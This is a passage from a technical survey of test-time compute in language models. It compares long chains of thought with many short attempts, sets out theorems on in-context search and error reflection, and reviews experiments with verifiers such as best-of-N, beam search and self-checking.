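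- some algorithm that asks (1 + δ)·2ld questions succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−dδ²/2);
- every algorithm that asks at most (1 − δ)·(3/2)ld questions succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + exp(−(3/4)dδ²).

The lower threshold follows from averaging. At each junction the algorithm has at least an even chance of picking the wrong route and spending 2l questions instead of l, so it spends at least 1.5l on average. A chain with a smaller budget succeeds only if it picks the right route more often than average over the whole graph, and this becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of junctions grows.

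With 400 junctions and δ = 0.2, for example, a chain with 2.4ld questions succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. A chain half as long has a success rate at most six in a million above that of a coin toss. A majority vote over these short chains needs exponentially many of them in d to be right even two-thirds of the time. A perfect verifier would not help much either, because almost none of the short chains reach a target. On large enough graphs, shortening the chain by little more than a quarter, from just above 2ld questions to just below 1.5ld, has the same effect.

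### Tests on trained transformers and R1's distilled model

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested the prediction by training small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with added dead ends. One model learned from examples of the shortest path. Another learned from records of a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can and then returns to the last junction with an untried route. A third learned only the final path from such a search, without the detours. They trained all three on the same number of tokens.

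On graphs of depth five, the model trained on full searches always produced a valid route to a target. The path model did so 11% of the time, and the shortest-path model almost never did. The shortest-path model could not identify the short route, so it guessed at every junction, and its success rate fell with depth as 1/(3·4^(d−1)), or 1 in 768 at depth five. When Mirtaheri and colleagues drew many samples from the two weaker models on graphs of depth three, the results followed the pass@k formula for independent guesses.

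They also trained the path model further by guess and check, using its own successful chains. After four rounds, its success rate on graphs of depth three rose from 21% to 92%. Its chains became longer, and the successful ones included backtracking from dead ends, which the original training examples did not contain. The model at first backtracked only by accident, and the further training reinforced this behavior.

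They also tested a real reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's chains of thought. The graph had a depth of two, with routes of length 3 and 9, and they renumbered its vertices at random 32 times. They made the model write 4,096 tokens per chain by replacing its stop signal with "wait", then cut the chains off at regular intervals and asked for an answer at each cut. The model needed about a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than chance. With shorter chains, voting among as many as 64 of them helped little. Two other open models, Qwen3-32B and s1-32B, showed the same pattern.

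This test confirms that there is a minimum useful length, but a graph with so few junctions cannot show exponential growth. The cut-off chains may also underestimate what a short chain can do. The models spent many of their first thousand tokens describing how they would approach the problem, which a model trained to be brief might have skipped.

### How much of the advantage is search

Part of the advantage in these theorems comes from serial computation. The two-path graph has no junctions, so the long chain never chooses between alternatives or backtracks. It wins because it can take more steps. The breadth-first search in the comparison with constant-length chains also explores the graph in a fixed order, without estimating which parts are promising.

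Bridge graphs are closer to guided search, because a chain can take a wrong turn and go back. But a chain that takes the long route doesn't have to go back, since that route also leads to the next junction. It only needs enough tokens to keep going. Dead ends are also easy to recognise because no unvisited neighbours remain, whereas in a mathematics problem a model can spend pages on a hopeless approach in which every line is correct. The graph results therefore establish that a long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones, but not that the gain comes from a model's judgment of its own work.

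Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their claim to the tasks they studied. They expect the best mix of long and parallel chains to depend on the problem, with extra chains helping more than extra length once each chain is long enough. How well backtracking works also depends on the problem. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that models trained to backtrack did well on Sudoku, where the tree of possible moves is deep, but did worse than repeated direct answers on the arithmetic game CountDown, where the tree is shallow.

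### A learner that returns to its last good step

In the theory set out in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025), the gain does come from judging failed work. The paper proposes the Diligent Learner, a way of training models to search. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), which turns the proposal into a training method, summarises its two main conditions. The learner must propose a correct next step with at least some fixed probability γ, and when a branch turns out to be wrong, it must return to the latest point from which a correct solution is still possible. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a depth-first search that meets these conditions keeps computation from growing exponentially, as redoing only the last step did in the ten-step problem.

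The result depends on γ staying well above zero as the problem gets longer. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, tested this with logic puzzles that become harder at every step. For small language models, γ fell faster than linearly with depth, while the strongest models partly avoided this decline. If γ keeps falling, the learner needs more and more proposals at each step, even if it backtracks perfectly.

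The Diligent Learner deletes failed branches from its context. A reasoning model normally keeps its failed attempts in the chain of thought, where they can improve or worsen what it writes next. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) extends the theory to this case.

### Lowering the probability of a faulty step

Wolf and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of complete attempts within one chain. Each attempt y consists of up to n steps, with at most W possible next steps at each point. Before any feedback, the model draws attempts from its ordinary distribution,

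P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

where x is the problem. This is the prior, meaning the model's initial guess about which attempts are likely to be right. Wolf and colleagues assume that from any correct partial solution, the model has at least a probability γ of taking another correct step.

When an attempt fails, the model reflects on it and names one step as faulty. The best step to name is the earliest error, the first step after which no correct solution is possible. Rejecting that step rules out everything that could follow it, whereas rejecting a whole attempt rules out only that attempt. The model need only name the earliest error with probability at least p_r, and only once it has made that error in at least m_r earlier attempts. When it misses the earliest error, it names a later faulty step in the same attempt.

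The model then becomes less likely to repeat the named step. A language model gives each possible continuation a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If h is the work so far and a is a possible next step, the new logit is

ℓ(a | x, C, h) = ℓ₀(a | x, h) − η · n(h, a; C),

where ℓ₀ is the original logit, C is the record of earlier attempts and reflections, n(h, a; C) is the number of times the model has named that step as faulty, and η is the strength of the update. Each naming multiplies the step's odds against its alternatives by e^(−η). Suppose a model initially picks a wrong step 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, with η = 0.5. After it has named the wrong step five times, it picks the right one 58% of the time, and after ten times, 94%.

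The next attempt may start from the beginning or from any earlier partial solution that doesn't include a step the model has already rejected. This rule keeps the model from looping.

### When polynomially many attempts are enough

Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.3 that a problem with a single correct solution needs only polynomially many attempts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model finds the solution within

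T = Õ( nW·m_r + (nW / (p_r·η))·log(1/γ) + (1/p_r²)·log(1/δ) )

attempts, where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

The proof counts the possible earliest errors in an attempt. The correct solution has at most n points where the model can leave it, with at most W wrong turns at each, so there are at most nW such errors. Once the model has named an error enough times, it practically never makes that error again. The required number of times is proportional to 1/η, and naming the error once takes about 1/p_r attempts on average. The term with m_r covers the attempts before the model has seen an error often enough to recognise it.

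Consider a problem with 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option that the model is initially equally likely to pick. Independent attempts succeed about once in a million tries. With η = 0.5, a wrong option's probability falls below 1% after reflections correctly name it as the earliest error ten times, so about 200 correct reflections are enough for all 20 steps. If half of the reflections find the earliest error, the model needs roughly 400 attempts to reach this point, and each new attempt then has an 87% chance of success.

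The formula depends on the probability γ only through its logarithm, so the theorem allows for a model that rarely proposes the right step. The number of options W matters more, because the model has to reject the wrong options one by one. In ordinary language there may be hundreds of possible bad steps. If the model's errors are spread thinly across them, rejecting one leaves the others almost as likely as before. The compute required still grows polynomially with the length of the solution, but it can be large in practice.

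The search also works when the model makes some mistakes in reflection. If the model wrongly rejects each correct step at most d times, the bound grows only in proportion to d.

### Errors found too late

The advantage can disappear if reflection finds late errors first. In Proposition 4.1, Wolf and colleagues suppose that reflection finds only errors in the second half of an attempt until it has ruled out all of them. If every wrong partial solution in the first half can continue in at least two ways, the probability of a right first step does not change for the first 2^(n/2) attempts. For n = 20, that is 1,024 failed attempts.

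This is because a wrong first step leads to at least 2^(n/2) different late errors, and each failed attempt can rule out only one of them. The update lowers the probability of the named step but doesn't change that of the first step, so the model keeps learning about the details of a plan that was wrong from the start.

This result depends on the update being local. A model that has failed fifty times after the same opening might become less likely to reuse that opening, even if it has never identified the opening as faulty. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that real models may compensate for late reflection in this way.

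In positive feedback, reflection raises the logit of a step that looks good. If the model does this to a wrong step that follows correct work, its chance of solving the problem falls (Proposition 4.2). The probabilities of all options at a given point sum to one, so making the wrong step more likely makes the correct ones less likely. If a right and a wrong step start out equally likely, a single mistaken boost with η = 0.5 reduces the right step's probability from 50% to 38%.

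Wolf and colleagues conclude that rejecting bad steps is safer than encouraging good ones, since a model cannot confirm that a step leads to a solution until it has the solution. The proposition alone doesn't prove this, because rejecting a good step also lowers the chance of success. They show that search still works with a limited number of wrong rejections, but they don't analyse whether it would also work with a limited number of wrong encouragements.

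### Whether training can produce the update

The theory needs to explain how a reasoning model could learn to act as if it kept a tally of rejected steps, since nobody programs it to do so. Wolf and colleagues prove that ordinary training on transcripts of an efficient search is enough. A model that predicts the next step of these transcripts accurately enough solves problems nearly as reliably as the original search, and the number of transcripts it needs is polynomial.

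They also consider a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns to add one more attempt at a time. If each reflection is right with probability p_r, where p_r is above one half, the best way to choose the next attempt is the same update rule, with η = log(p_r/(1 − p_r)). A reflection that is right 80% of the time should therefore divide the odds of the named step by four. They stress that this is not a model of how reinforcement learning works in practice. The result shows that the update would be worth learning, but not that training on final answers teaches it.

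### Measurements on small reasoning models

Wolf and colleagues first simulated the search on random trees with three options at each point. The compute needed for independent sampling grew exponentially with depth, while the compute for search with early error detection grew much more slowly. When errors could only be detected late, the compute for search also grew exponentially. The simulation used the theory's own rules, so it confirms the mathematics but does not test whether language models follow those rules.

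To test whether a language model can find early errors, they wrote chains of arithmetic and solutions to linear equations, put one wrong calculation into each, and carried its result through the later steps. They then asked Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to find the earliest error. It often named the right step and less often named a later one. This task is easier than the one in the theorem because the model was told to look for an error and could find it by redoing each calculation. Recognising that an approach to a competition problem was the wrong choice may require understanding where the solution was heading.

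They next tracked two small models from DeepSeek's R1 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on the 2025 AIME. About every thousand tokens, they interrupted the chain, told the model to answer, and sampled 100 answers to estimate its chance of being right at that point. In chains that ended correctly, this chance usually rose in several stages, with occasional drops, while in chains that ended in a wrong answer it fluctuated but stayed low.

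Wolf and colleagues also measured how the chance changed between one "wait" and the next in the successful chains. Most changes were small, some were negative, and a few were large and positive. They interpret this as a sign that the model shifts probability between competing solutions instead of steadily accumulating useful work. The data fit that interpretation, but they also fit serial computation, because a chain that carries out one long calculation and corrects a few slips along the way would also show setbacks and sudden gains. The general rise in successful chains is weak evidence for either view, since the researchers selected those chains for ending in the right answer.

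In a related experiment, they had the model answer, added "wait", let it continue for 100 or 1,000 tokens, and asked again. On some problems, its chance of being right rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while on others it stayed the same or fell. They note that the model may have used the extra tokens for new reasoning as well as for checking old work, so the gains cannot be attributed to reflection alone.

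### Returning to rejected steps

Real models conflict most clearly with the theory on the rule against resuming from rejected work. Wolf and colleagues counted the failed chains on the AIME in which the model repeatedly returned to a partial solution it had already rejected. They tried both greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the more probable ones.

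| Model | Failed chains with loops, greedy decoding | Failed chains with loops, nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-2.5-7B | 52% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 28% |

Larger models and models that sampled at random looped less. Wolf and colleagues consider loops a major cause of failure, but they did not report how often successful chains contain loops, so we can't tell from their figures how much harm the loops do. A model may start looping only after it has failed to find a way to solve the problem.

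Wolf and colleagues list loops among the limitations of their theory, along with several others:

- On hard problems, the model may give a correct step practically no probability, in which case no amount of inference compute will find the solution.
- Real reflections may come late, or may encourage a promising direction instead of rejecting a bad one.
- Trained models may only roughly follow the update rule.
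- The theorem treats p_r and m_r as fixed, although a model may need far more failures to recognise an error in a longer solution. If p_r shrinks or m_r grows exponentially with length, the advantage disappears.
- The bounds describe the worst case and depend on n and W, which are hard to estimate for real problems.

They therefore present the theorem as conditions under which search inside a chain is efficient, without claiming that today's reasoning models generally meet them.

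### Training with and without verification

Another theorem, from *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025), compares methods that use a verdict on the model's work with methods that only imitate good examples. The first group includes reinforcement learning on correct answers and best-of-N with a trained verifier. The second group trains a model on solutions from an expert, such as a stronger reasoning model or a search program. The theorem is easy to mistake for evidence about filtering and guided search.

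Setlur and colleagues give the model a budget of H tokens and score each attempt by how much of the budget is left when it reaches the correct answer. A model that solves a problem after 400 of 1,000 tokens scores about 600. They prove that with n training examples, imitation can fall short of the best achievable score by an amount proportional to H/√n, while the shortfall of a simple method with a verifier is at most proportional to H/n. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the budget, the gap between the methods grows like √H, so quadrupling both doubles the gap.

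The result requires that the original model's solutions to the same problem vary widely in length and quality, and that the model have a reasonable chance of producing one clearly better than its average. An imitator has to learn from a mixture of efficient and wasteful solutions without a signal distinguishing them, which a verifier provides.

In experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were trained to imitate chains containing several wrong attempts followed by a correct one. Best-of-N with a trained verifier reached the same accuracy as this imitation with about an eighth of the inference compute. Imitation was about two points better on problems where the solutions varied little, and almost five points worse where they varied most.

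This result does not show that filtering beats guided search. Setlur and colleagues built the training chains by joining separately sampled attempts, so later attempts did not respond to errors in earlier ones. The imitator was therefore learning to write out guess and check in a single chain, by the test of whether a judgment changes what comes next. Best-of-N is also guess and check, with a better selector.

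The methods with verification are just as mixed, since they include best-of-N, beam search, and the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1. Setlur and colleagues explicitly left aside whether a search happens inside the chain or in a program around the model. Their theorem supports using verification, whether in training or at inference, and whether to filter or to guide.

### How early the model finds an error and whether it avoids it

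In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, filtering and guided search differ only in the values of a few parameters. An efficient search must detect errors early, and detecting them must have a lasting effect on later attempts. If η is zero, identifying a faulty step has no effect on the next attempt, so the process is pure filtering, however good the reflections are. If η is large but reflection finds only late errors, the model changes its later steps and keeps making the same early mistake.

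Wolf and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for reflections that identify a step up to Δ steps after the earliest error, provided that the model moves back to earlier steps once it has ruled out the later ones. The delay multiplies the main term of the bound by 1 + W + W² + … + W^Δ, where W is the number of options at each point. With three options, the factor is 4 for a delay of one step, 13 for two steps and 364 for five. A model that detects its errors five steps late may therefore need hundreds of times as many attempts as one that detects them immediately.

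Researchers can measure both numbers in any model whose chain of thought they can read, by inserting an error, counting the steps until the model flags it, and then counting how often the model returns to the rejected step. Wolf and colleagues measured error detection in a Qwen model on simple arithmetic, and loops in DeepSeek's models on competition problems. Researchers would need both measurements for the same model on the same problems to predict from the theorem how much that model gains from a longer chain.

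## Experiments that add a separate verifier

The theorems take a verifier's accuracy as given. To find out what real verifiers achieve, researchers leave a model unchanged and use an external program to run filtering or guided search. They choose the number of attempts, the verifier and when it runs, so they know which method produced a gain.

These experiments cannot show which method a reasoning model uses. If running beam search around a model raises its accuracy, that doesn't show that a reasoning model does something similar inside its chain of thought. If beam search doesn't raise accuracy, a reasoning model could still use guided search inside its chain, because it can reverse an earlier judgment there, while most search programs act on each score only once. Also, most of the models tested were ordinary language models that hadn't had the training that produces long chains of thought.

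### Repeated sampling with and without an automatic check

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how pass@k grows as a model makes more attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt. With 250 attempts per issue, it solved 56% at least once. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

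They found that such curves often rise in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts, and an exponentiated power law fits them. Schaeffer and colleagues derived the same type of curve from the spread of pass rates across a benchmark. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench points gives about 32% at ten attempts and 50% at a hundred, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds 16 or 17 points.

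In programming and formal proof, an automatic check can turn a higher pass@k directly into more solved problems. Elsewhere, the accuracy of the selected answers can be far below pass@k. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, drew 200 solutions per problem from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one solution was right for 73% of the 15 problems on one 2024 AIME exam, but a majority vote was right for only 27%. The figures were 96% and 33% on a set of spatial reasoning puzzles, and 99% and 92% on MATH.

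Part of this gap comes from lucky guesses. One of the test sets uses logic puzzles about liars, each with three yes-or-no answers. That allows only eight possible replies, so 200 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. A verifier that checks the reasoning should reject a guessed solution even when its answer is correct.

### Why a few false acceptances limit filtering

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the pass rate is p, the share of accepted answers that are right is

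p / (p + (1 − p)·f).

This formula does not include the number of attempts, because further sampling adds right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. With a pass rate of 1/1,024, as in the ten-step problem, and a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers, only about 9% of accepted answers are right. The program accepts its first answer after 91 attempts on average, and the chance that 91 attempts include a right answer is less than 10%. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 9,200 wrong answers.

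*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines this problem. Resampling is attractive because a program can in principle keep generating solutions until one is correct. But for most programming and reasoning tasks, the available verifiers are unit tests or language models acting as judges, and both accept some wrong solutions. The formula implies that these errors reduce accuracy most on hard problems. If the pass rate is one half and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, 99% of accepted answers are right.

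If the two checks made independent mistakes, a second check would raise the share of right answers in the example from 9% to 91%. But a wrong answer that passes one check is often convincing, so it is likely to pass the next one too.

Best-of-N avoids the fixed limit by returning the answer with the highest score, not the first acceptable one. But the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the top score among ten equally bad answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the answer's true score, and among a thousand it is 3.2 above. A right answer has to score higher than that to be chosen. Thrun and Schwartz described this bias in 1993 in work on reinforcement learning. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) applies it to language models and derives a critical search width, beyond which considering more candidates lowers accuracy.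 It analyzes beam search and treats best-of-N as the special case of a search one step deep.

### Gemini as its own verifier

Zhao and colleagues tested how much accuracy a model can gain by checking and filtering its own answers. They had Gemini check each of the 200 solutions up to 50 times. In each check, Gemini rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The solution's score was the share of positive verdicts. If the three best solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, Gemini compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the program returned the one with the most wins.

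The table shows the number of problems solved. LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions, and o1-preview is an early version of o1.

| Method | AIME 2024 (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Gemini, majority vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Gemini, best of 200 by its own checks | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
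| o1-preview, one attempt | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Gemini writes every solution without seeing the others or any verdict, so this method is filtering, although Zhao and colleagues call it search. The results show that filtering alone can bring an ordinary model to the level of an early reasoning model. However, a full run on one AIME problem needs about 130 million output tokens, or roughly $650 at Gemini's public price, while o1-preview had one attempt. On the other benchmarks, a first round of ten checks per solution removed the weakest candidates and reduced token use by about 70%.

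The comparison with o1-preview is also less certain than it looks in the table. Each Gemini score comes from a single run, and a lead of one problem on a 15-problem exam could easily be chance. The o1-preview scores are published figures. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-preview themselves, it scored lower on the AIME (26% instead of 44%) but higher on LiveBench Reasoning (77% instead of 67%), beating Gemini's 69%.

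They measured Gemini's errors as a verifier on 120 solutions to six earlier AIME problems and 1,080 solutions to hard MATH problems. With the threshold set to balance the two kinds of error, Gemini rejected 7% of right solutions and accepted 7% of wrong ones on the AIME. On MATH it rejected 14% of right solutions and accepted 17% of wrong ones. If one in 200 solutions is right, only 6% of those accepted by a verifier with the AIME error rates would be right.

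One AIME problem shows how the method can do better than that. Only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, compared with 36% for the answer 1 and 76% for the best-scoring wrong answer. Accepting every solution that scored above 50% would have left three different answers, but the program found the right one by ranking the scores. More checks would not have helped reject the best-scoring wrong answer, because Gemini accepted it about three-quarters of the time.

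On problems with at least one right solution in the sample, Zhao and colleagues found that selection became more accurate as the number of solutions increased to 200. They explain that a larger sample is more likely to contain a right solution that is also clearly written, and clear solutions are easier to verify. A larger sample can also give wrong answers more chances to score well, which would make selection less accurate. Which effect is stronger depends on how convincing the best wrong solutions are. On LiveBench's olympiad questions, checking did slightly worse than a majority vote, which they attribute to an unusual question format that did not suit their method.

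Comparing solutions with one another was important to the method. Without pairwise comparisons, Gemini's score on MATH fell from 467 to 457, below the majority vote. When two solutions disagree, the verifier can look for a mistake at the point where they differ. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) built comparison into a small trained verifier that reads the model's internal activations for all the candidate answers at once. The verifier improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives when used with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 family.

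Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write long chains may do something similar to their method inside a chain. They did not test this.

### Beam search against best-of-N

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, compared filtering (best-of-N) with guided search (beam search), using the same model and verifier for both. They tested PaLM 2-S*, an older Google model, on 500 MATH problems. They trained the step verifier on roll-outs. Best-of-N used only the score after the last step, while beam search used the score after every step.

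With a small budget, beam search was more accurate than best-of-N, but it became less accurate as the budget grew towards 256 attempts. A more elaborate search that looked up to three steps ahead before scoring each step generally did worse than the other methods with the same amount of compute. Looking three steps ahead quadruples the compute needed for each attempt.

To see where beam search helped, Snell and colleagues estimated the model's pass rate on each problem from 2,048 samples and sorted the problems into five equal groups by difficulty:

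- On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not.
- On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N.
- On the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

They attribute the decline on easy problems to the search exploiting the verifier's mistakes. Some of the selected solutions repeated steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. If a model usually gets a problem right without guidance, the search can improve little, but it can still find solutions that the verifier overrates. On moderately hard problems, correct solutions are rare enough that the benefit of steering towards them outweighs this harm. On the hardest problems, the model hardly ever generates correct steps, so the verifier has almost none to select.

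Choosing the better method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with up to four times less compute, for example 16 attempts instead of 64. This comparison excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

Snell and colleagues also trained a version of the model to revise its own answers, which is closer to what might happen inside a chain of thought. The training examples contained up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. At the same number of attempts, a sequence of revisions was more accurate than independent attempts. They conclude that the model learned from its mistakes, but part of the gain could come from the model not repeating answers it can see. The model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the program still needed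 a verifier or a vote to choose among the revisions. Accuracy was highest on easy problems when all the attempts were in one sequence, and on harder problems when the program mixed sequences with independent attempts.

### When the search discards every good path

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) investigated why guidance loses its advantage. It tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on MATH and on the easier school problems of GSM8K. One step verifier estimated whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other estimated whether each step was correct. At each step, beam search generated eight candidates for every path it kept. A problem counted as solved if any finished solution was right, so the results do not depend on how a final answer is selected.

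The table gives the percentage-point difference between beam search and repeated sampling in the share of MATH problems solved, for DeepSeekMath with the first type of verifier. The difficulty levels are MATH's own.

| Difficulty | One finished solution each | 32 finished solutions each |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
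| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |

Beam search had a large lead when each method produced one finished solution, but it fell behind on every level when each produced 32. Its deficit on level 5 grew to 32.8 points when the training data contained no level 5 problems. Beam search also wrote about eight times as many steps for the same number of finished solutions. Its lead with one solution therefore came partly from extra compute, and its deficit with 32 would be larger if both methods used equal compute.

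The results seem to conflict with those of Snell and colleagues, who found beam search most useful on moderately hard problems, even with large budgets. The results may differ because the two groups measured different things. Snell and colleagues scored only the answer that the verifier selected. Yu and colleagues gave repeated sampling credit for every right answer in the sample, even if a real system could not have picked it out. Beam search gains less from this way of counting because the paths it keeps often share their first steps, so its solutions tend to be similar.

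Yu and colleagues then looked for the step at which each failed search went wrong. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of several roll-outs from it reached the right answer. Depending on the model and test set, 77% to 89% of the failures occurred because the search discarded all its valid partial solutions. In the rest, the model produced no valid candidate at some step. These figures may somewhat overstate how often the verifier caused the failure, since a lucky roll-out can make an unsound partial solution count as valid.

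A wrong rejection does more harm in beam search than in the ten-step problem, where the system could draw the step again, because beam search never returns to a candidate it has discarded. Suppose the verifier has a 5% chance at each step of ranking every valid path too low to keep. The search then keeps a valid path through ten steps 60% of the time, and through thirty steps only 21% of the time. Best-of-N runs the risk of a bad ranking only once, when the verifier ranks the finished answers.

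More candidates do not necessarily solve this. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of first-step candidates to 256, more problems had a valid candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one barely improved and sometimes declined. The search failed most often when valid candidates were rare, which is also when guidance would help most.

They tried two simple remedies at the selection stage. In one, the program chose candidates at random with a preference for high scores, and its selections kept a valid path 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often. In the other, the program finished each partial solution once and scored the result. This worked best when the program ignored the partial solution's own score, which suggests that the verifier scored finished solutions more accurately than partial ones.

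*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) supports this explanation with a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and a process reward model from the same family. Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search beat best-of-N, although both took more compute. The verifier's scores became less reliable as solutions got longer. The comparison covered only 23 problems, so it could have missed a modest advantage for tree search. But the result points to the same difficulty that led DeepSeek to give up on tree search, which is estimating how promising a partial text is.

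### Correct steps and promising steps

A verifier that looks only for mistakes will give a high score to text that restates the question or lists its conditions without making progress. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared a verifier of correctness with one trained to predict whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer. The generator was a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, and both verifiers came from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

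The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, with the average number of generated tokens per question.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote among 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Vote among 25, weighted by verifier score | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search, scoring correctness | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search, scoring prospects | 58.7% | 12,337 |
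| Random acceptance using both scores, then a vote | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Beam search guided by correctness used more than 30 times as many tokens as a single attempt and was less accurate on average. It raised accuracy from 70.6% to 77.4% on problems from MATH, the source of the verifier's training data, but lowered it from 56.0% to 44.8% on science questions. In a smaller test with 100 questions per benchmark, accuracy on science questions began to fall once the same search kept three paths with three candidates each.

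The method in the last row, which Fadeeva and colleagues designed, is meant to use a verifier without trusting it completely. The model proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with probability

(V·Q)^α,

where V is the estimated probability that the step is correct, Q is the estimated probability that the solution will succeed from there, and α sets how strictly the program follows the scores. If V is 0.9 and Q is 0.8, the program accepts the step 72% of the time with α = 1 and about 4% of the time with α = 10. After five rejections it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring high scores. It writes five solutions in this way and takes a majority vote.

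Because acceptance is random, a good step with a low score can still be accepted in any of the five solutions, whereas beam search would remove it from all of them. The program never erases a step it has accepted, unlike the methods of Botta and colleagues and of Rohatgi and colleagues.

These results suggest that guidance can beat filtering by a few points when the program doesn't rely too heavily on the verifier. But token counts understate how much compute guidance takes, because the verifier is much larger than the generator. Including the verifier, the guided method used about six and a half times as much compute as the majority vote among 25 attempts. With that much compute, the vote could have used about 160 attempts. The verifier-weighted vote is a fairer comparison because it also runs the verifier, and the guided method beat it by 3.7 points with about 15% more compute.

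### How well verifiers judge difficult steps

Most of these experiments used school or competition problems with short answers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 42% of them wrong, including steps that lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

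Pandit and colleagues measured 29 verifiers with a balanced score,

2ar/(a + r),

where a is the verifier's accuracy on correct work and r its accuracy on incorrect work. A verifier that accepts everything scores zero. At finding the first error in a solution, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier and easier test, but only 37.3 on the new one. GPT-5 scored 69.7. The comparison is somewhat hard on process reward models, since developers usually train them to predict whether a step can lead to the right final answer, not whether a proof justifies it.

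Weak verifiers failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. The published scores for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 10% of wrong ones. With those error rates, the ten-step problem would take roughly 7,000 steps on average, compared with 10,240 with no step check. GPT-5's scores imply fewer than 150, so the benefit of guidance depends heavily on the verifier. These estimates assume that a verifier's mistakes on different steps are independent, which is probably too favourable.

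Verifiers that reasoned for longer did better. When judging individual steps, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a balanced score of 61 at its low reasoning setting and 75 at its high one. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 short checks made hardly any difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that o1-preview identified 69% of the wrong solutions in a difficult test set, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. The training that produces long chains of thought may therefore also make a model better at the judgments guided search requires.

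A reasoning model that guides its own chain has to find its own mistakes. Pandit and colleagues had each of the three models grade its own solutions, and on most problems the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would have had equal shares, so the models were catching some of their errors. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps whichever model wrote them. The models were grading finished solutions and were explicitly asked to look for errors.

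## One long chain against many short ones at equal compute

Experiments with a separate verifier do not show whether a reasoning model guides its own work. One way to test this is to compare the accuracy of a single long chain with that of a set of short, independent attempts that use the same total compute.

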